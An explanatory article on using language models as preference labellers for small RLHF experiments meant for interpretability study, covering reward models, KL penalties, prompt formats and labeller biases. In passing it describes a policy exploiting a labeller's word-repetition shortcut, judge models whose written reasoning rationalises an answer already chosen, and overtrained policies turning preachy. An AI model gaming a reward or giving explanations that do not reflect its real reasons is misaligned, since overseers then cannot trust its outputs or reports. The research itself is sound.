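# Using language models as preference labellers in small reinforcement learning from feedback experiments

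## The proposal and the background it needs

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare two answers to the same question and mark the better one, and the training makes answers like the better ones more probable. Human comparisons are expensive, so many projects have another language model compare the answers instead, which is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). Most of this work aims to build a better assistant, but a few researchers use the same methods to train models small enough to examine in detail, so they can find out how training on preferences changes the network internally.

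Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, described an experiment of this kind as problem 8.13 in *200 COP in MI*, part of a list of two hundred open problems in mechanistic interpretability that he began to publish in December 2022. Researchers in this field use a network's weights and internal activity to work out what it computes. The problem is to train a toy RLHF model of one or two layers on a simple task and then interpret it. "Getting human data is expensive, so you can use a larger language model", he wrote. He thought GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) or GPT-J (6 billion) would probably be good enough, and GPT-3 (175 billion) definitely would be. He also warned that training the model would be "a massive slog, let alone interpreting it", and he gave the problem a D, the hardest of his four grades. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a community spreadsheet of the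 list, lists no finished work on this problem, though volunteers fill it in by hand and may have missed something.

The neighbouring problems on the list show that Nanda wanted to know how a model after RLHF differs from an ordinary language model, whether it contains machinery for longer-term planning, and whether anyone could interpret the network that supplies the reward. He knew of little work on that last question. He acknowledged that reinforcement learning was not his own area, and he thought the field should first understand even one simple system trained this way.

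### What is inside a small language model

A language model takes text split into tokens (words or parts of words) and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Multiplying these probabilities along a response gives the probability of the whole response. If the three tokens of a short answer have probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the answer has a probability of 0.02. A language model is therefore a distribution over texts and, given a prompt, over responses. In reinforcement learning, such a distribution is called a policy, and training a policy means moving probability from some responses to others.

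Nearly all current language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) set out much of the terminology that interpretability researchers use for them. An embedding turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. That vector begins the token's residual stream, a running total to which every layer adds its output. In a typical layer, attention heads move information from the residual streams of earlier tokens to the stream of the current one, and then a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms each token's vector separately. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the total into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and a softmax function converts the scores into probabilities.

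In a model with attention heads and no MLPs, the residual stream is exactly the sum of the embeddings and the heads' outputs, as *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) explains. A token's score therefore splits into parts, and an experimenter can work out how much of a given prediction came from each head.

The number of layers limits what such a model can compute. With no layers, it can predict only from the current token ("Obama" after "Barack"). One layer of attention adds what Elhage and colleagues call skip-trigrams, in which a head links the current token B to some earlier token A and adjusts the probability that C comes next. Induction heads, which need two layers, match the current token to an earlier occurrence and raise the probability of the token that followed it. A one-layer policy without MLPs can thus respond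 to a reward only by changing associations between two or three tokens, which is a good reason to keep the task simple.

Elhage and colleagues left MLPs out of most of their analysis because they had made much less progress in understanding them. Some two-layer models with MLPs have since become tractable. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) represents one such model as a graph of six nodes and identifies four circuits, small sets of components that each carry out one computation. In the simplest circuit, the first attention layer averages over the sequence to get the frequency of each symbol, and the first MLP turns those frequencies directly into a prediction. Nanda's problem requires roughly this standard of explanation, but for a model that has also been trained with reinforcement learning.

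### From comparisons to a trained policy

RLHF is meant for goals that nobody can write down as a formula. Lambert's introductory book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains the intuition that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one, for both people and AI models. This also makes an AI labeller plausible, since a model might choose sensibly between two answers even if it couldn't write an ideal one.

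Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) divide the usual pipeline into three stages in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians that shares its main title with Lambert's book. The first stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to answer in roughly the right form by next-token prediction on example prompts with good responses. The second stage trains a reward model. Someone samples several responses to each prompt, a rater marks which of two is better, and a network learns from these preference labels to give a single number to any prompt and response. This network is often a pretrained language model with a one-number output in place of the usual scores over the vocabulary. In the third stage, the language model, now called the policy, writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, commonly proximal policy optimisation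 (PPO), raises the probability of the responses that scored well.

SFT trains on a fixed set of examples, but in the reinforcement learning stage the policy generates its own training data, so the data changes whenever the policy does. Nanda expected this to make the course of training especially hard to interpret.

The step from comparisons to numbers relies on the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives the probability that a rater prefers response A to response B as

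P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here r is the reward and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose the reward model gives A a 2.0 and B a 0.9. The difference is 1.1, so the predicted probability that the rater picks A is σ(1.1), or about 0.75. Adding 100 to both rewards does not change this probability. Comparisons determine only the differences between rewards, as Liu and colleagues point out, so a reward of 2.0 has no meaning by itself. To fit the reward model, the experimenter adjusts its parameters to make the rater's actual choices as probable as possible.

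Elo-type chess ratings come from the same formula, according to *Conclusion*, the closing chapter of a Stanford text on learning from preferences. The chapter also cautions that models of this family make assumptions about human choice that may not hold. These include the assumption that every response has a place on a single scale of quality and, in the basic version, that all raters share that scale. An experiment with one language model as its only labeller meets the second assumption but could still fail the first. If the labeller prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no single scale can match its preferences.

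With a reward model in hand, the experimenter trains the policy to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here x is a prompt, y is a response written by the policy π, and π_ref is the reference model, usually a frozen copy of the policy taken after SFT. The first term is the expected reward, the average score of the policy's responses. Maximising this term alone would push the policy towards whatever the reward model scores highest, including responses it scores highly only by mistake.

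The second term, the KL penalty, reduces the reward as the policy moves away from the reference model. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over the policy's own responses, of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)), the logarithm of how much more probable each response has become. If the reference model gives a certain response one time in a thousand and the policy gives it one time in ten, the response has become 100 times more probable. The natural logarithm of 100 is about 4.6, so with β at 0.1 the penalty subtracts 0.46 from the reward each time the policy produces that response.

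The effect of β is easier to see in the policy that would maximise this objective exactly. Liu and colleagues show that this policy multiplies each response's probability under the reference model by e^(r/β), then rescales the results so that they sum to one. Suppose the reference model produces responses A and B, with rewards 1.1 apart, equally often. With β at 1, the optimal policy produces A three times as often as B, which matches the rater's preference. With β at 0.1, the ratio is about 60,000 to one. A low β thus turns a mild preference into a near-certainty and amplifies any error in the reward model in the same way.

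The formula also implies that a response with almost no probability under the reference model needs a very large reward to become common. In practice, the policy must produce that response by chance before it can be rewarded. This kind of reinforcement learning mostly selects among things the model could already do, which limits very small policies because a one-layer model can do very little.

### Text, labels and rules

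People use the phrase "AI feedback" for several arrangements that have little in common. Often they share only the use of a larger model, and some don't use one. They are easier to tell apart with an example request like the ones Lambert uses: "Write a short poem about a goldfish and start each sentence with the letter g."

A larger model could write a few thousand such poems, and the small model could train on them by next-token prediction. This is SFT on AI-written training text, and it involves no comparisons between poems. Alternatively, the small model could write two goldfish poems and the larger model could pick the better one. The pick is an AI preference label, and RLAIF in the strict sense means training on such labels. In a third method, a few lines of code check the first letter of every sentence and return 1 or 0, so the reward comes from a rule rather than a model's judgement.

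Lambert describes a hybrid method in which the experimenter asks a model for a poem once with a constraint and once without, then stores the constrained poem as the preferred one. The resulting pair looks like preference data and trains a policy in the same way, but its label comes from how the experimenter built it, not from a labeller choosing between the poems.

Anyone who studies the trained model's internals needs to know which training setup produced it. A policy trained on a larger model's text has learned to imitate that model. When the reward comes from a rule, the experimenter knows exactly what was rewarded and can look for a circuit that computes the same rule. AI labels make the policy harder to interpret, because it was trained towards a reward model's estimate of a labeller's preferences, and either the estimate or the preferences may be wrong. A strange feature in the policy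 could have come from the labeller, the reward model or the policy itself.

It is not entirely clear whether Nanda wanted the larger model to produce example answers as well as preference labels. He suggests using one as a substitute for "human data", paraphrased in the community spreadsheet as using GPT-3 to generate the data, which would cover both. But he asks for an RLHF model, and RLHF adds comparisons to SFT, so he more likely meant preference labels.

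### What counts as small, and why choose it

"Small" here includes models from a one-layer transformer, through GPT-2 (124 million parameters in its smallest version), to open models with a few billion parameters. Models grow in width (the length of each token's vector) as well as depth (the number of layers). Liu and colleagues give the vector length as 768 in the smallest GPT-2, 4,096 in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA and 12,288 in GPT-3, which has 96 layers.

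Cost is the clearest reason to stay at the low end. Lambert estimates that a smaller contract for human preference data costs about $500,000 and takes about six weeks to deliver, and that much of the data in the early batches will probably be discarded. He adds that preference data works best when the responses come from the model being trained or a closely related one. This rules out the cheaper option of reusing an existing human dataset, because the responses in those datasets come from far more capable models and look nothing like the output of a one-layer transformer. A language model is therefore almost the only affordable labeller for a toy policy. The three that Nanda named date from 2019 to 2021, and much stronger ones are now available.

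Small models also make it practical to repeat training runs. Two runs that differ only in their random seed can produce different policies, so a single run cannot show whether an odd circuit came from the preference labels or from chance. If a policy takes an hour to train, a researcher can train twenty with different seeds.

With a small model, the experimenter also has every weight and can record every activation at every stage of training, which is not possible with a commercial model behind an interface. Even when the weights are open, a larger model can be harder to interpret. In a one-layer model, each MLP neuron adds directly to the scores for the next token. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway through a 50-layer model, the residual stream carries signals from a hundred times as many neurons as it has dimensions, and passes them to a hundred times as many neurons in later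 layers. They expect such bottlenecks to be unusually hard to interpret.

A smaller model is not necessarily easier to interpret. Nanda advises training the smallest model that works, but he holds this view weakly because a small network may pack more features into fewer dimensions, making them harder to separate. In his experience, small language models were easier to interpret than large ones, but small image models were harder. How far findings from a toy model would apply to larger models is also uncertain. Elhage and colleagues reported that induction heads remain at least partly relevant in much larger models, but those heads arise from next-token prediction, and what reinforcement learning adds to a one-layer model might have no counterpart in a 96-layer model.

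## How a language model produces a preference label

A language model only assigns probabilities to next tokens, so to make it compare two responses, an experimenter has to write a prompt whose next token would be the answer. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) describe a simple way to do this in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, which is still a good starting point. They labelled pairs of Reddit summaries and pairs of chatbot replies using versions of Google's PaLM 2 models that had been tuned to follow instructions but not yet trained with reinforcement learning.

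### From a prompt to a probability

A prompt for labelling summaries can have four parts. A preamble describes the job ("You are an expert summary rater") and asks for an output of 1 or 2. A few solved examples may follow. Next comes the text to label, with its two candidate summaries numbered. The prompt ends with "Preferred Summary=", so that the model's next token is likely to be a digit.

The experimenter can get a label without generating any text, by running the model once over the prompt and reading the log-probabilities of "1" and "2" as the next token. Suppose these are −0.3 and −1.7, which correspond to probabilities of 0.74 and 0.18. The remaining 0.08 belongs to other tokens, such as a line break. A softmax over the two log-probabilities leaves those tokens out and rescales the two probabilities to sum to 1, so "1" gets 0.74 / (0.74 + 0.18), or 0.80. The label is then a probability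 of 0.80 that the first candidate is better.

Language models often favour the candidate in a certain position, and small models do so more (the next section gives figures). Lee and colleagues therefore ran every comparison twice, swapping the candidates the second time, and averaged the results. Suppose the model prefers response A with probability 0.80 when A comes first and 0.45 when it comes second. If the experimenter records only the winner each time, the first run favours A and the second favours B, so the two labels cancel out. Averaging the probabilities instead gives 0.625, a weak preference for A. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that corresponds to a reward difference of ln(0.625 / 0.375), or about 0.51.

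Averaging the log-odds would also work, and gives 0.64 here. It removes the position bias exactly if position adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of whichever response comes first. The two methods differ noticeably only when one of the probabilities is close to 0 or 1.

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared two ways of combining a model's judgments from both orders of a response pair. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts that each come with a preferred and a rejected response. Taking the most likely verdict from each order and then combining the two verdicts gave 56.7% accuracy, with ties counted as half right. Averaging the probabilities before taking a verdict raised accuracy to 73.1%. So even when the verdicts from the two orders conflict, the sizes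 of the probabilities still carry some information about which response is better.

### Written principles

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) had already used almost the same method at Anthropic in *Constitutional AI*. Their prompt contains, in order, a conversation, a principle for choosing between two replies, the replies as options (A) and (B), and the words "The answer is:". The model's probabilities for the two options, rescaled to sum to one, become the label. Under one principle, the labeller judges which reply is less harmful and chooses the one that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely say.

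The team wrote 16 such principles and drew one at random for each comparison. A model produced all 182,831 harmlessness labels this way, while people still labelled helpfulness. Bai and colleagues report that mixing principles gave a more robust reward model than using a single principle throughout, though they describe this as a qualitative impression. They also found that changing the principles could change the trained policy. Some policies became preachy and accusatory after too much training, and rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help.

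A follow-up paper, *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues, 2023), tested how specific a principle has to be. It compared four principles for each of five traits, such as a stated desire for power, with general instructions to choose what is best for humanity. Reward models trained on labels from the general instructions were only slightly worse at penalising the five traits. Detailed principles still gave finer control over particular harms.

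A written principle suits a small experiment mainly because it is easy to change. An experimenter can label the same pairs once for cheerfulness and once for formality, train two policies from the same starting point, and know that only the principle differed. Drawing from 16 principles would make the comparison less clear, because nobody could say exactly which preference the policy should have learned. One principle is probably better here, even if it is somewhat less robust.

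### Soft and hard labels

A soft label keeps the probability the language model assigns to one response being better than the other. A hard label records only the preferred response, so probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 produce the same label, and a reward model trained on hard labels learns as much from near-ties as from clear preferences.

Bai and colleagues found that soft labels led to much better results than hard ones when the labeller answered directly. They suspected this was because the labeller's probabilities were fairly well calibrated, meaning that among comparisons labelled 0.7, the favoured reply is better about 70% of the time. The case for soft labels is weaker if the labeller is badly calibrated.

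If the labeller reasons in writing before it chooses, its soft labels become almost hard. The reasoning usually ends by naming a winner, and the model then repeats that choice with a next-token probability close to 1. Bai and colleagues dealt with this by clamping, which moves any probability outside a chosen range to the nearest end of it. With a range of 0.4 to 0.6, a label of 0.98 becomes 0.6. That range worked better than 0.2 to 0.8, and without clamping the policies learned to give more extreme responses.

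Other experimenters want more confident labels. The judge in *Preference learning made easy* (2025) averages both orders, then divides the log-odds by 0.2 to simulate a more opinionated rater. This would turn the 0.625 from the earlier example into 0.93. Neither adjustment changes which response wins, but both change how strongly the reward model separates the two responses, so experimenters should report any adjustment they make.

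### Other ways to ask

The most common alternative is a written verdict, in which the labeller writes a short explanation and then names the winner in a fixed format. Lambert reproduces the prompt from MT-Bench, an influential chat benchmark, with instructions to give a short explanation, then a letter for the first response, the second or a tie, and to ignore the order and length of the responses. Prompts have changed little since. *The Weakest Link* (2026) has a judge compare two correct solutions to a maths problem, explain the difference in two or three sentences, and finish with "A wins", "B wins" or "Tie".

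Written verdicts work with commercial models that return only text, but they give hard labels. Sampling the verdict repeatedly and counting the results can recover a probability, but it takes many samples to be precise. With ten samples, the estimate of a 0.625 preference has a standard error of about 0.15. Allowing ties doesn't seem to help either. With Llama-3.1-8B, Wang and colleagues got 74.2% accuracy from a two-way choice, 73.2% when they added a tie, and 70.0% on a five-point scale.

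A labeller can also score one response at a time. Lee and colleagues had PaLM 2 rate a response from 1 to 10, then multiplied each possible score by its probability and added up the results. Suppose response A gets a 6 with probability 0.2, a 7 with 0.5 and an 8 with 0.3, for an average of 7.1. Response B gets the same scores with probabilities of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, for an average of 6.7. The most likely score is 7 for both, so an experimenter who reads only the top token would record a tie.

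Such ties are common. On a scale of 1 to 9, Wang and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B's most likely scores tied on 35% of RewardBench pairs, and the average scores still identified the better response in 69% of those ties. Across all their models and prompts, using the average beat using the top token in 92 of 120 comparisons. Stopping the scale at 9 also avoids a problem with tokenisers that split "10" into two tokens, which makes the probability of "1" include cases where the full score would be "10".

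The experimenter can also turn two score distributions into a soft label. If they draw one score at random from each, A's is higher with probability 0.47, B's with probability 0.17, and the two tie with probability 0.36. Counting a tie as half a win for A gives a label of 0.65. The labeller sees each response alone, so there is no order to swap. Some experimenters skip the comparison and train on the score itself, which a later section covers.

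A simpler score comes from a yes-or-no question such as "Is this text cheerful?" The experimenter subtracts the logit for "No" from the logit for "Yes", which gives the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. If "Yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "No" has 0.3, the score is ln 2, or 0.69. When "Yes" is nearly certain, the score changes much more than the probability does. Probabilities of 0.99 for "Yes" and 0.01 for "No" give 4.6, while 0.999 and 0.001 give 6.9. The difference between two responses' scores can be used directly in the Bradley-Terry formula. The score is also convenient for interpretability, because both logits are computed from the same final residual stream and their difference corresponds to a single direction in it.

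The best format seems to depend on the labeller's size. Wang and colleagues recommend direct comparison for large models such as GPT-4o, which reached 90.5% on RewardBench with comparison and 88.0% when scoring responses separately. Llama-3.1-8B did better with separate scores (79.3%) than with comparisons (74.2% at best). They suggest that a model needs to be stronger to benefit from seeing both responses at once. They measured agreement with human choices but did not train any policies on the resulting labels.

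### Does the wording matter?

Lee and colleagues compared their prompts by how often PaLM 2 Large agreed with human raters. In the base preamble, they only asked which response is better. In the detailed one, they gave instructions like those human raters get, and for summaries they defined coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality. For the reasoning prompts, they had the model write an explanation, then pasted it into the prompt and read off the two probabilities as before.

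| Prompt | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 76.1% | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| Base, two examples | 75.7% | 66.8% | 72.1% |
| Base, reasoning | 77.5% | 69.1% | 70.6% |
| Detailed | 77.4% | 67.6% | 70.1% |
| Detailed, reasoning | 78.0% | 67.8% | 70.1% |
| Detailed, eight examples | 69.8% | not reported | not reported |

Most of these differences are small. Each figure comes from 3,000 to 4,000 pairs and has a standard error of just under one point, so a gap of half a point could easily be noise. The large drop with eight examples is less likely to be noise. To check whether poorly chosen examples caused the drop, the team tried ten different single examples with the base prompt, and none did better than using no example. They suggest that the model already understood the task and the examples distracted it.

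Sampling several explanations and averaging the resulting labels also lowered agreement on summaries, from 78.0% with one explanation written at temperature zero (always taking the most likely token) to 72.8% with 16 explanations sampled at temperature 1. Bai and colleagues had found a small gain from averaging over five explanations. The higher temperature may explain the drop, since agreement fell steadily as temperature rose, while using 4 samples instead of 16 made almost no difference.

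It is less clear how much a better prompt improves the trained policy. Lee and colleagues trained one policy on labels from the base prompt and another on labels from the detailed prompt with reasoning. People preferred the second policy's summaries 59% of the time, or 55% after a correction for length. But the second policy's reward model agreed with human raters less often than the first's did (74.2% against 77.9%). With only two policies, this mismatch could be due to chance, but it is a reason not to choose a prompt on agreement alone.

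### Reasoning judges and rubrics

PaLM 2 is now several generations old, and many current models can produce a long chain of reasoning before they answer. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested how this reasoning affects judging accuracy. They used Qwen3 models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, which are affordable on most academic budgets and have a thinking mode that the user can switch on or off. For the 4-billion model, thinking raised accuracy by about 10 points on average and used less than twice the computation. Adding seven solved examples to the prompt raised accuracy by 4.5 points and used about eight times the computation, because the model has to read the examples every time.

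Wang and colleagues reached almost the opposite conclusion. When their models scored responses, asking for a brief explanation first lowered accuracy in 30 of 40 comparisons. With Llama-3.1-8B scoring one response at a time, accuracy fell from 79.3% to 72.7%. They attribute this to the narrowing that Bai and colleagues had noticed, in which the explanation commits the model to one view and removes the information in the spread of probabilities. The smaller models did benefit from explaining first when they compared responses directly.

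Differences in the experiments help explain why the two results disagree. Qwen3's developers trained it to reason at length, whereas Wang and colleagues asked ordinary instruction-tuned models for a short explanation. Jayarao and colleagues also sampled their answers, so their scores for non-thinking models didn't reflect how well those models spread probability across the answers. The benefit of thinking also depends on the question. Thinking raised the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 77% to 96% on RewardBench's reasoning questions, but only from 95% to 96% on its easy chat questions. A toy task such as choosing the more cheerful of two sentences is closer to the chat questions, so reading the probabilities directly is a sensible default.

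The written reasoning is also poor evidence of why the labeller chose as it did. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025) reports on Qwen3 models that compared entities by a numerical attribute. Thinking made them 5 to 9 points more accurate, but in many of the traces the researchers inspected, the model seemed to settle on an answer first and then produce numbers to support it. An experimenter therefore can't rely on the labeller's explanations alone to learn what a policy was rewarded for.

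Rubrics, which are written checklists of what counts as a good response, help in a narrower set of cases. Jayarao and colleagues wrote separate rubrics for each part of RewardBench. On the safety questions, a rubric raised the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 84% to 95%, compared with 88% for thinking, and raised the 1.7-billion model's from 72% to 84%. It lowered the 0.6-billion model's accuracy from 48% to 44%, although Jayarao and colleagues describe the advantage as consistent across sizes. On reasoning questions, rubrics barely helped the 4-billion model and slightly hurt the 1.7-billion one.

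Their explanation is that safety judgements depend on a policy. The rubrics specify what a proper refusal contains and penalise refusing harmless requests, criteria that a model might not infer from the word "safe". An experimenter with an unusual preference should need a rubric for the same reason. A model probably needs no rubric for "prefer the more cheerful story", but it does need one for "prefer stories in which the animal gets home, unless someone carries it".

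If a task has a right answer, giving it to the labeller can help more than any advice on how to judge. In *S2J* (2025), judging accuracy rose to around 95% when the prompt contained the correct answer. Without it, models misjudged between 14.9% and 35.2% of the problems they could solve themselves. But a rule-based reward may work better than a labeller for tasks this easy to check.

### Can GPT-2 XL or GPT-J do this?

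GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, the two cheaper labellers on Nanda's list, are base models, trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. Given a prompt that asks for a 1 or a 2, a base model might instead write another question or the rest of an imaginary web page.

The softmax can hide this failure. If "1" has a probability of 0.004 and "2" has 0.001, rescaling gives 0.80. This is the same label as in the earlier example, even though the model has put 99.5% of its probability on something other than an answer. Anyone who uses a base model as a labeller should record the combined probability of the two answers before rescaling.

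Base models can work as labellers if the prompt includes solved comparisons. Bai and colleagues and Kundu and colleagues both used pretrained models without further tuning and put such examples at the top of each prompt. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) also uses examples for base models, but not for instruction-tuned ones, whose judgements shifted by at most four percentage points when the researchers added examples. Anthropic's labeller, however, had 52 billion parameters, almost nine times as many as GPT-J and 35 times as many as GPT-2 XL.

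Evidence from smaller models is less encouraging. Even with instruction tuning, the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model got 64% of RewardBench's easy chat pairs right and did worse than chance on the hard ones. *Preference learning made easy* fine-tunes Pythia-2.8B, a base model between GPT-2 XL and GPT-J in size, to answer "A" or "B" on labelled pairs, each included in both orders. The fine-tuned model reached 68.8% accuracy. That is usable, but the fine-tuning requires existing preference labels, which the labeller was supposed to provide.

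The prompt must also fit in the model's context window, which is 1,024 tokens for GPT-2 XL and 2,048 for GPT-J. Lee and colleagues' detailed prompt for summaries averaged 830 tokens before any examples, so a comparison prompt for GPT-2 XL needs very short responses and examples. "1" and "2" should be the right answer equally often in the examples, or the model may just copy the more common one.

It may be easier to score each response separately using next-word prediction, which the model was trained to do, than to ask the model to compare them. The experimenter adds the words "The mood of this text is" to each response and compares the probabilities of "cheerful" and "gloomy" as the next word. If these are 0.02 and 0.005 for response A, its score is the log of their ratio, ln 4, or 1.39. If they are both 0.01 for response B, its score is 0. The difference of 1.39 gives a soft label of 0.80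 in favour of A. Some texts make any adjective more likely, and using the ratio removes most of that effect.

This method needs no instructions or examples and has no position bias, but it measures how likely a word is, which isn't quite the same as how cheerful the text is. Language models tend to repeat words from their context, so a response that already contains the word "cheerful" will probably score well, and a policy could learn to exploit this during training. The experimenter can avoid that particular shortcut by measuring how much more probable the whole response is after "Here is a cheerful story:" than after "Here is a gloomy story:". That score adds up evidence from every token, so long responses tend to get more extreme scores, and the experimenter should keep lengths similar.

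For most purposes, there is no longer a good reason to use a base model. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model is smaller than GPT-J and labelled 95% of the easy chat pairs correctly without examples or thinking. A base model still makes sense if the experimenter wants a labeller that has had no preference training. Instruction-tuned models have usually had some, and their labels may reflect preferences that the prompt doesn't specify.

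## How accurate the labels are and which biases they carry

Some errors in preference labels are random, and a reward model trained on enough labels can average them out. Others are systematic, such as favouring the longer response, and the reward model learns them. The most common measure of label quality, agreement with people, doesn't distinguish random errors from systematic ones.

### Agreement with human raters

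To measure agreement, the experimenter turns each soft label into a choice, so that 0.6 for response A counts as choosing A, and calculates how often that choice matches a human rater's. Random guessing gives 50% agreement. On Reddit summaries, Lee and colleagues measured 78.0% for PaLM 2 Large, 73.8% for the small version and 62.7% for the extra-small one. They compared these results with an earlier estimate that human raters agree with one another on 73% to 77% of pairs in the same dataset. By this measure, the largest labeller appears to be as good as a person.

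That comparison favours the labeller because the team tested it only on summary pairs that human raters had scored 1, 2, 8 or 9 on a nine-point preference scale, where the rater was confident. The human figure covers the whole dataset, including close calls. The team did not filter the dialogue pairs this way, and its best prompts reached only 69.1% for helpfulness and 72.1% for harmlessness on those pairs.

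Even a perfect labeller would not match human labels 100% of the time, because human raters make mistakes. If each rater picks the better response with probability a, and raters err independently, two raters agree with probability a² + (1 − a)². If they agree 75% of the time, a is about 0.85, so a perfect labeller would match a single rater on only about 85% of pairs. A reward model trained on human labels gives a more practical target. Lee and colleagues trained such reward models, which matched held-out human choices on 79.3% of summary pairs, 76.0% of helpfulness pairs and 72.1% of harmlessness pairs.

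### What small open models can do now

Li, Peng and Xu (2026), in *Backbone-Adaptive Evidence Routing for Robust Pairwise LLM Judging*, tested two open models with 8 billion parameters. With a plain comparison prompt, run in both orders, the models chose the right response this often:

| Benchmark | What the labels record | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | Preferred and rejected responses from earlier datasets | 81.9% | 75.2% |
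| HH-RLHF | Human choices between chatbot replies | 60.1% | 56.8% |
| JudgeBench | Correct and subtly incorrect answers | 58.5% | 49.6% |

Lee and colleagues took their dialogue pairs from HH-RLHF, so 60% is well below what a reward model can reach on similar data. The same Qwen model looks good or nearly useless depending on the benchmark.

Reported accuracy also depends on the scoring rule. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) counted a judge as wrong whenever its verdict changed with the order of the responses, so a judge that tossed a coin each time would score 25% rather than 50%. It reported 40.9% for Llama-3.1-8B, 56.6% for GPT-4o and 80.9% for o3-mini, a reasoning model from early 2025.

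Larger models are usually better labellers. *SESSE* (2026) reports that, with an ordinary reasoning prompt, Qwen2-VL-7B was 69.8% accurate and Gemini 2.5 Flash 94.5% accurate on the RewardBench pairs that the paper's own method could decide. Training a small model specifically to judge can close much of this gap. In *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), the labeller must pick the best of four responses, so guessing gives 25%. Prompted Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.5%, while two ready-made reward models with 3 and 8 billion parameters scored 74.7% and 84.1%. Such a reward model could label ordinary chat cheaply, but an experimenter can't instruct it to prefer, say, cheerful stories.

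Specialised judges don't always transfer to new data, either. *CompassJudger-2* (2025) reports that an earlier 7-billion-parameter judge in the same series got 77.4% on one benchmark and 47.4% on another. The best question format also changes with the task. Wang and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B did better on RewardBench when it scored responses separately. But *To Reason or to Fabricate* (2026) reports that small judges guessed almost at random when scoring single reasoning traces and were more reliable when comparing pairs. None of these benchmarks uses text like the output of a one-layer model, so a small project has to test its labeller on its own task.

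### Random error and systematic bias

Suppose an ideal labeller would prefer response A with probability p, and the real labeller gives the opposite answer with probability e, whatever the responses contain. The observed preference for A is

p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = (1 − 2e)p + e.

With p at 0.8 and e at 0.2, this comes to 0.68. The preference is weaker, but A is still ahead. Subtracting one half from both sides makes the effect clearer:

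observed preference − 0.5 = (1 − 2e)(p − 0.5).

Random flips at an error rate of e multiply the margin by 1 − 2e, which is 0.6 when e is 0.2. They reverse the margin only if the labeller is wrong more than half the time. The standard error of a measured preference shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so the experimenter can make up for the smaller margin by collecting about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels. This is 2.8 times as many at an error rate of 0.2 and 25 times as many at 0.4.

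Random error shrinks the estimated differences between rewards, and it shrinks large differences the most. When e is 0.2, a true preference of 0.8 is observed as 0.68, which under the Bradley-Terry model reduces the reward difference from 1.39 to 0.75. No observed preference can exceed 0.8 at this error rate, so the estimated difference cannot exceed 1.39, however much better one response is.

A systematic bias depends on what is in the responses. Suppose each extra word in a response adds 0.02 to the log-odds that the labeller prefers it. If response A is better by 1.0 in log-odds but response B is 60 words longer, the log-odds for A are 1.0 − 1.2 = −0.2, and the labeller prefers A with probability 0.45. More labels would only estimate that probability more precisely, and a reward model fitted to them would score longer responses higher even at equal quality.

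A labeller that makes many random errors can be more useful than a more accurate one with a consistent bias. Lee and colleagues' results fit this. They trained one policy on labels from the extra-small PaLM 2, which agreed with people only 62.7% of the time, and people still preferred the policy's summaries to the SFT model's in 68% of comparisons. The policy trained on the large PaLM 2's labels was preferred to the SFT model in 71%, and the difference between the two win rates was not statistically significant. The reward model trained on the extra-small model's labels agreed with human choices 66.4% of the time, slightly more often than the labeller itself, though on different test pairs. That could happen if some of the labeller's errors were random and averaged out.

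Beyond a certain point, extra accuracy may do little to improve the trained policy. Malik and colleagues trained policies with 17 reward models. Those that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2 led to similarly good policies, provided they suited the policy in other ways.

### Position

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) recounts that researchers testing judges on MT-Bench in 2023 reported biases towards certain positions, long answers and the judge's own answers. Position bias is the easiest to detect, because the experimenter only has to swap the responses and ask the judge again.

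Lee and colleagues counted how often a labeller chose the same position after the two responses swapped places, and so preferred a different response. The large PaLM 2 did this on 18% of pairs, the small one on 21% and the extra-small one on 56%. In these cases the large model nearly always chose the first position, while the two smaller models chose the second, so an experimenter can't assume the direction of the bias.

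An unsure labeller will also contradict itself when the responses are swapped, so changed verdicts don't prove position bias. Awuni and colleagues calculated that if a judge picks its favoured response with probability p each time, independently, its two verdicts conflict with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than 50%. In their tests of judges with 27 to 72 billion parameters from four open model families, the verdicts conflicted on 55.4% of pairs overall, ranging from 42.1% for Qwen 2.5 to 78.8% for Gemma 2. A judge that ignored the responses and picked the first one 88% of the time would produce Gemma's figure. The extra-small PaLM 2, at 56%, was also above the 50% that noise alone could produce.

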